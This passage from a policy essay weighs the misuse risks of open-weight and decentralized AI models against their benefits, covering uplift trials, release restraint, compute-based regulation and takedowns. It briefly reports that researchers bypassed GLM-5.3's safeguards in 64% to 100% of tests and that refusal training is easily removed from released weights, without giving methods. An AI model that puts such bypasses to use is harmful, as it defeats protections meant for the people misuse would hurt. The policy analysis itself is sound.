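The most direct way to estimate the last term is a human uplift trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these trials, which give one group access to a model and compare its performance on a task with that of a group without access. The trials are hard to do well. If three of ten people succeed with the model and one of ten without it, the model may have tripled the success rate, but chance could easily produce the same result.

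The answer also depends on what the comparison group can use. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but most evaluations still don't test for this systematically. Developers sometimes compare a new model with other open models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a coding model did no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests, and its developers concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk.

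Comparing a new model with its predecessor is reasonable for a single release, but the baseline moves with each release. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the model before it, every release looks almost harmless in this comparison, even though together they raise the chance by 63%.

### Keeping dangerous models unreleased

If police struggle to keep a website closed, they have little hope of recalling a file that thousands of people have copied. AISI stresses that a developer who publishes a model's parameters permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. On this view, enforcement will fail, so the only reliable control is not releasing a dangerous model.

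Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in April 2026, when it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. They also criticize the release of GLM-5.3, whose safeguards they bypassed with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

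The argument is convincing for models that could cause extreme harm, because even one person misusing them matters. But it requires every capable developer to hold back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters after a two-week delay for safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai used the MIT license, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders about four months.

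Those months were useful, but a longer delay would require governments to agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers some basis for such an agreement. It describes the risks of open-weight models as "an area of mutual interest" because the models spread across borders.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, says the company's open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. But AISI warns that people who have a model's parameters can often reverse this training easily, so it is more likely to stop casual misusers than determined ones.

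### Relying on intermediaries

Few people argue that pressure on companies would be enough by itself, but researchers who favor regulating computing power come close. In Ansari's summary of their case, governments can detect computing power, deny access to it and measure it, so they can control it in a way that they can't control data or finished models. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. One proposal would have them add up those hours and issue a warning as the customer approached a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data.

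Most use of open-weight models probably also passes through companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. Dolphin's developers report a sustained capacity of about 9,400 tokens a second, or roughly 800 million a day, so Fireworks handles about 50,000 times as many tokens as Dolphin can.

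Even Delphi Digital, which considers decentralized inference inevitable, expects the big intermediaries to obey a government ban. In its scenario, the US government bans a powerful Chinese model in late 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft refuse to host it, OpenRouter doesn't list it, GitHub removes all traces of it, and Hugging Face eventually gives in.

This could work well against common misuse, because most spammers will use whatever is cheap and convenient. It would do much less against the two people in the rare case. They need only a few graphics cards or perhaps $1,000 of computing, which is far below any plausible threshold. They also have a strong reason to look for a supplier who won't refuse, and MaxiDed's merchants easily found such suppliers.

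Governments may also decide not to apply the pressure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated banning open models during the summer and decided against it.

### Whether private use makes the networks beside the point

Rescorla argues that restricting open-weight models can't stop criminals from using them, because capable ones are already widely available. Uren agrees, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Rescorla says governments should instead concentrate on what misusers do after they get a model. This would include controlling the ingredients for biological and chemical weapons, watching for suspicious orders, and helping hospitals, utilities and underfunded software projects fix their systems against hacking.

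Saxe adds, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that no single task limits most of the cybercrime economy, so AI agents that criminals run privately could help them at many stages. If these writers are right, policing decentralized networks is mostly a distraction.

They are probably right about misuse that a small model can handle, such as writing phishing emails, but for now the strongest models are far too large for a laptop. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 372 gigabytes of memory. Someone without the hardware has to rent it from a company, which can refuse, or use a network. Networks therefore matter most for people who want a powerful model but lack the money or skill to run one.

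That group may shrink quickly. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but has less than half as many parameters (320 billion). If models of the same ability keep getting smaller, the case for policing networks will weaken and Rescorla's advice will become more urgent. Much of that advice is worth following anyway, because it reduces harm whichever tool an attacker uses.

Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn, but doesn't conclude that police should give up on them. Although several malware services that police disrupted in 2024 and 2025 returned within three to six months, their customers had to spend time rebuilding and became more suspicious of one another.

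### Accepting some abuse for the sake of freedom

Supporters of open and decentralized AI point to people whom a gatekeeper might ignore or exclude. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a phone model that works offline. Mozilla emphasizes that none of them asked permission. Singh, Lu and colleagues argue in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that central stores of health records invite breaches, and that a few companies have too much power over how everyone else uses AI. Delphi Digital sees decentralized inference mainly as a hedge against censorship by governments or AI companies.

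Some of these supporters have a stake in the outcome. Mozilla develops open-source software, and Delphi Digital's readers may invest in the networks it covers. None of them says how much abuse the benefits would justify, and Delphi Digital explicitly declines to judge whether making a banned model available would be good. But their underlying argument is the same as that of Tor's defenders, who say that a gatekeeper with the power to refuse criminals can also refuse dissidents, and that an authoritarian government will use that power if it exists.

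But most of the examples don't need a permissionless network. The farmers need a small open-weight model on a phone. A patient who wants privacy is better off running a model at home than using one split across strangers' machines, because the strangers can probably read the prompts. Protected hardware would help, though Delphi Digital acknowledges that the user would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Singh and colleagues recognize that anonymity lets malicious participants act without accountability. They propose well-equipped "super-nodes" to enforce guardrails, but this would again give some parties the power to refuse users.

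The remaining benefit goes to people who can't run a good model themselves and whose government or suppliers would cut them off. It is real, much like the benefit of onion services to whistleblowers. In the common-misuse example, it would outweigh the added harm if the average user gained more than about 13 cents a year over the next-best alternative. In the rare-misuse example, the average user would have to gain $20, or $3,000 if there were 300 would-be attackers instead of two. The case for tolerating abuse is therefore strong for a network that runs only models of modest ability, but much weaker for one that runs any model its users want.
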